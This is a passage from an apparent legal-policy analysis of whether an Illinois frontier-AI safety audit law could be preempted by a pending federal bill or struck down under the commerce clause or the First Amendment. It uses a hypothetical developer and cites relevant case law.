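Under the bill, a model's catastrophic risk is at an acceptable level if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This is much harder to judge than whether Birch ran a test on time, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about it.

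If the bill passed without section 9, the Agency could probably designate it under section 17. The definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same, and developers would have to report more kinds of incident, including the theft of a model's weights when nobody is hurt.

Section 9 would leave some companies with no audit requirement. Suppose a retailer has $20 billion in yearly revenue, has trained one frontier model and has spent $300 million on AI in three years. Illinois requires it to have an audit. The federal bill wouldn't, because a large developer under that bill must have spent at least $1 billion. But section 9 would still exempt the retailer from the Illinois audit, because it covers every company that trains an AI model, whatever its size.

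The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal audits. Section 9 has no delayed start, while large developers would have up to a year after enactment to write a federal framework. If the bill became law in December 2027, Illinois would lose its audit requirement just before the first audit, and federal auditors might have no framework to check until December 2028.

The July text would leave Illinois some powers. It preserves generally applicable laws, so the attorney general could still investigate a false safety claim as consumer fraud. It also preserves state procurement rules, so Illinois could perhaps refuse to buy AI from a developer that hadn't been audited. A developer would argue that this was the banned audit requirement in another form.

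By late 2026 the sponsors were changing their approach. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast reports that the updated bill calls for "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep those that are more protective.

The Illinois audit might not survive even that. If the new text keeps the assessments in the table, Illinois is weaker on most points for very large developers. It is stronger for the retailer, which would otherwise face no audit. The result would depend on whether officials or judges compared the laws as a whole, duty by duty, or company by company.

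Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). A bill that overrides stronger state laws will probably struggle there, while the president could veto one that protects them. Congress could still reach a deal during 2027, but the audit is more likely than not to reach its starting date without a federal statute blocking it.

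### What a court might do

A developer or trade association could sue before facing a penalty and ask a federal judge during 2027 to suspend the audit duty while the case continued. Plausible plaintiffs include the Justice Department and NetChoice, which asked the governor to veto the bill and often sues over state internet laws.

A developer could argue that federal law preempts the audit by implication. Courts accept this argument if a company can't obey both laws, if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or if Congress has left no room for state rules. The argument would be weak now because there is no federal audit law to conflict with. It would be stronger if Congress passed one without mentioning state laws, but Morrison Foerster thinks section 17 would help Illinois, since a developer could satisfy both governments with one federal audit. This would work only if the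 Agency designated the federal law. If it refused without a good reason, the developer would have a much better case.

The other two objections rest on the Constitution itself, so they don't require any new federal law. (Developers could also argue that forced disclosure takes their trade secrets without compensation, but the right to redact makes that claim weak.)

**Interstate commerce.** The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer that, even when Congress hasn't acted, a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate commerce far more than the local benefits justify. A developer would argue that Illinois is regulating activity in California. Birch trains its models, holds its safety meetings and keeps its records outside Illinois, and it can't run one safety program for Illinois customers and another for everyone else.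 If 20 states each required a separate $2 million audit, the audits would cost $40 million a year, or 8 percent of the smallest covered company's revenue.

Illinois can reply that the Act treats companies alike wherever they are based, and that states often impose rules with large effects elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from other states. The Court rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls business outside the state. Illinois also has an interest in preventing an incident that could kill its residents. It is so far the only state with such an audit, so the cost of 20 such audits is hypothetical.

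The pork case doesn't fully answer this objection. Four of the nine justices would have let the producers try to prove that the burden was too heavy. California was also regulating meat sold in California, whereas the Illinois audit covers models that a developer uses only internally, perhaps entirely in another state. The audit is most open to challenge where it covers those internal models. A court could limit the audit to models with some connection to Illinois, but the auditor would then miss some of the riskiest ones.

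Congress could remove the objection, because it can authorize states to burden interstate commerce. A federal law that expressly allowed stronger state audits would therefore protect the Illinois audit from both this challenge and preemption.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. Illinois requires a developer to write and publish a framework, then publish an outside auditor's criticism of how it followed that framework. A developer that considers catastrophic risk far-fetched would have to explain publicly how it measures that risk.

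Illinois would reply that companies have long had to disclose facts about their business, including audited accounts. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. The statement "Birch released its August update without the required test" fits that description well because it concerns whether Birch kept its own promise. Birch also remains free to publish its disagreement.

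The framework is harder to defend than the audit report. Courts have been suspicious of laws that make companies give opinions on disputed subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. That court doesn't cover Illinois, but in 2006 the one that does struck down a state law requiring an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, partly because the label expressed an opinion. A developer would say that which abilities "could pose a catastrophic risk" is also a matter of opinion. Illinois could answer that it leaves that opinion to the developer and only asks the company to describe its procedures.

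xAI's challenge to California's training-data law raises the same objection. The Ninth Circuit had not decided the case as of late November 2026, but it may soon give some guidance. Its decision wouldn't bind courts in Illinois, and it might not carry over to a risk framework, which is less plainly factual than a list of data sources.

A successful speech challenge might end only part of the system, because the Act is severable, meaning a court can strike down one provision and leave the rest in force. If a judge blocked the duty to publish the audit report, the audit could still go ahead, and the developer might still have to send the report to officials. Illinois could then amend the Act so that the Agency published the report itself, which would largely answer the complaint about forced publication. If the judge blocked the framework duty instead, the Act would still require an audit,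 but the auditor would lose most of what it checks.
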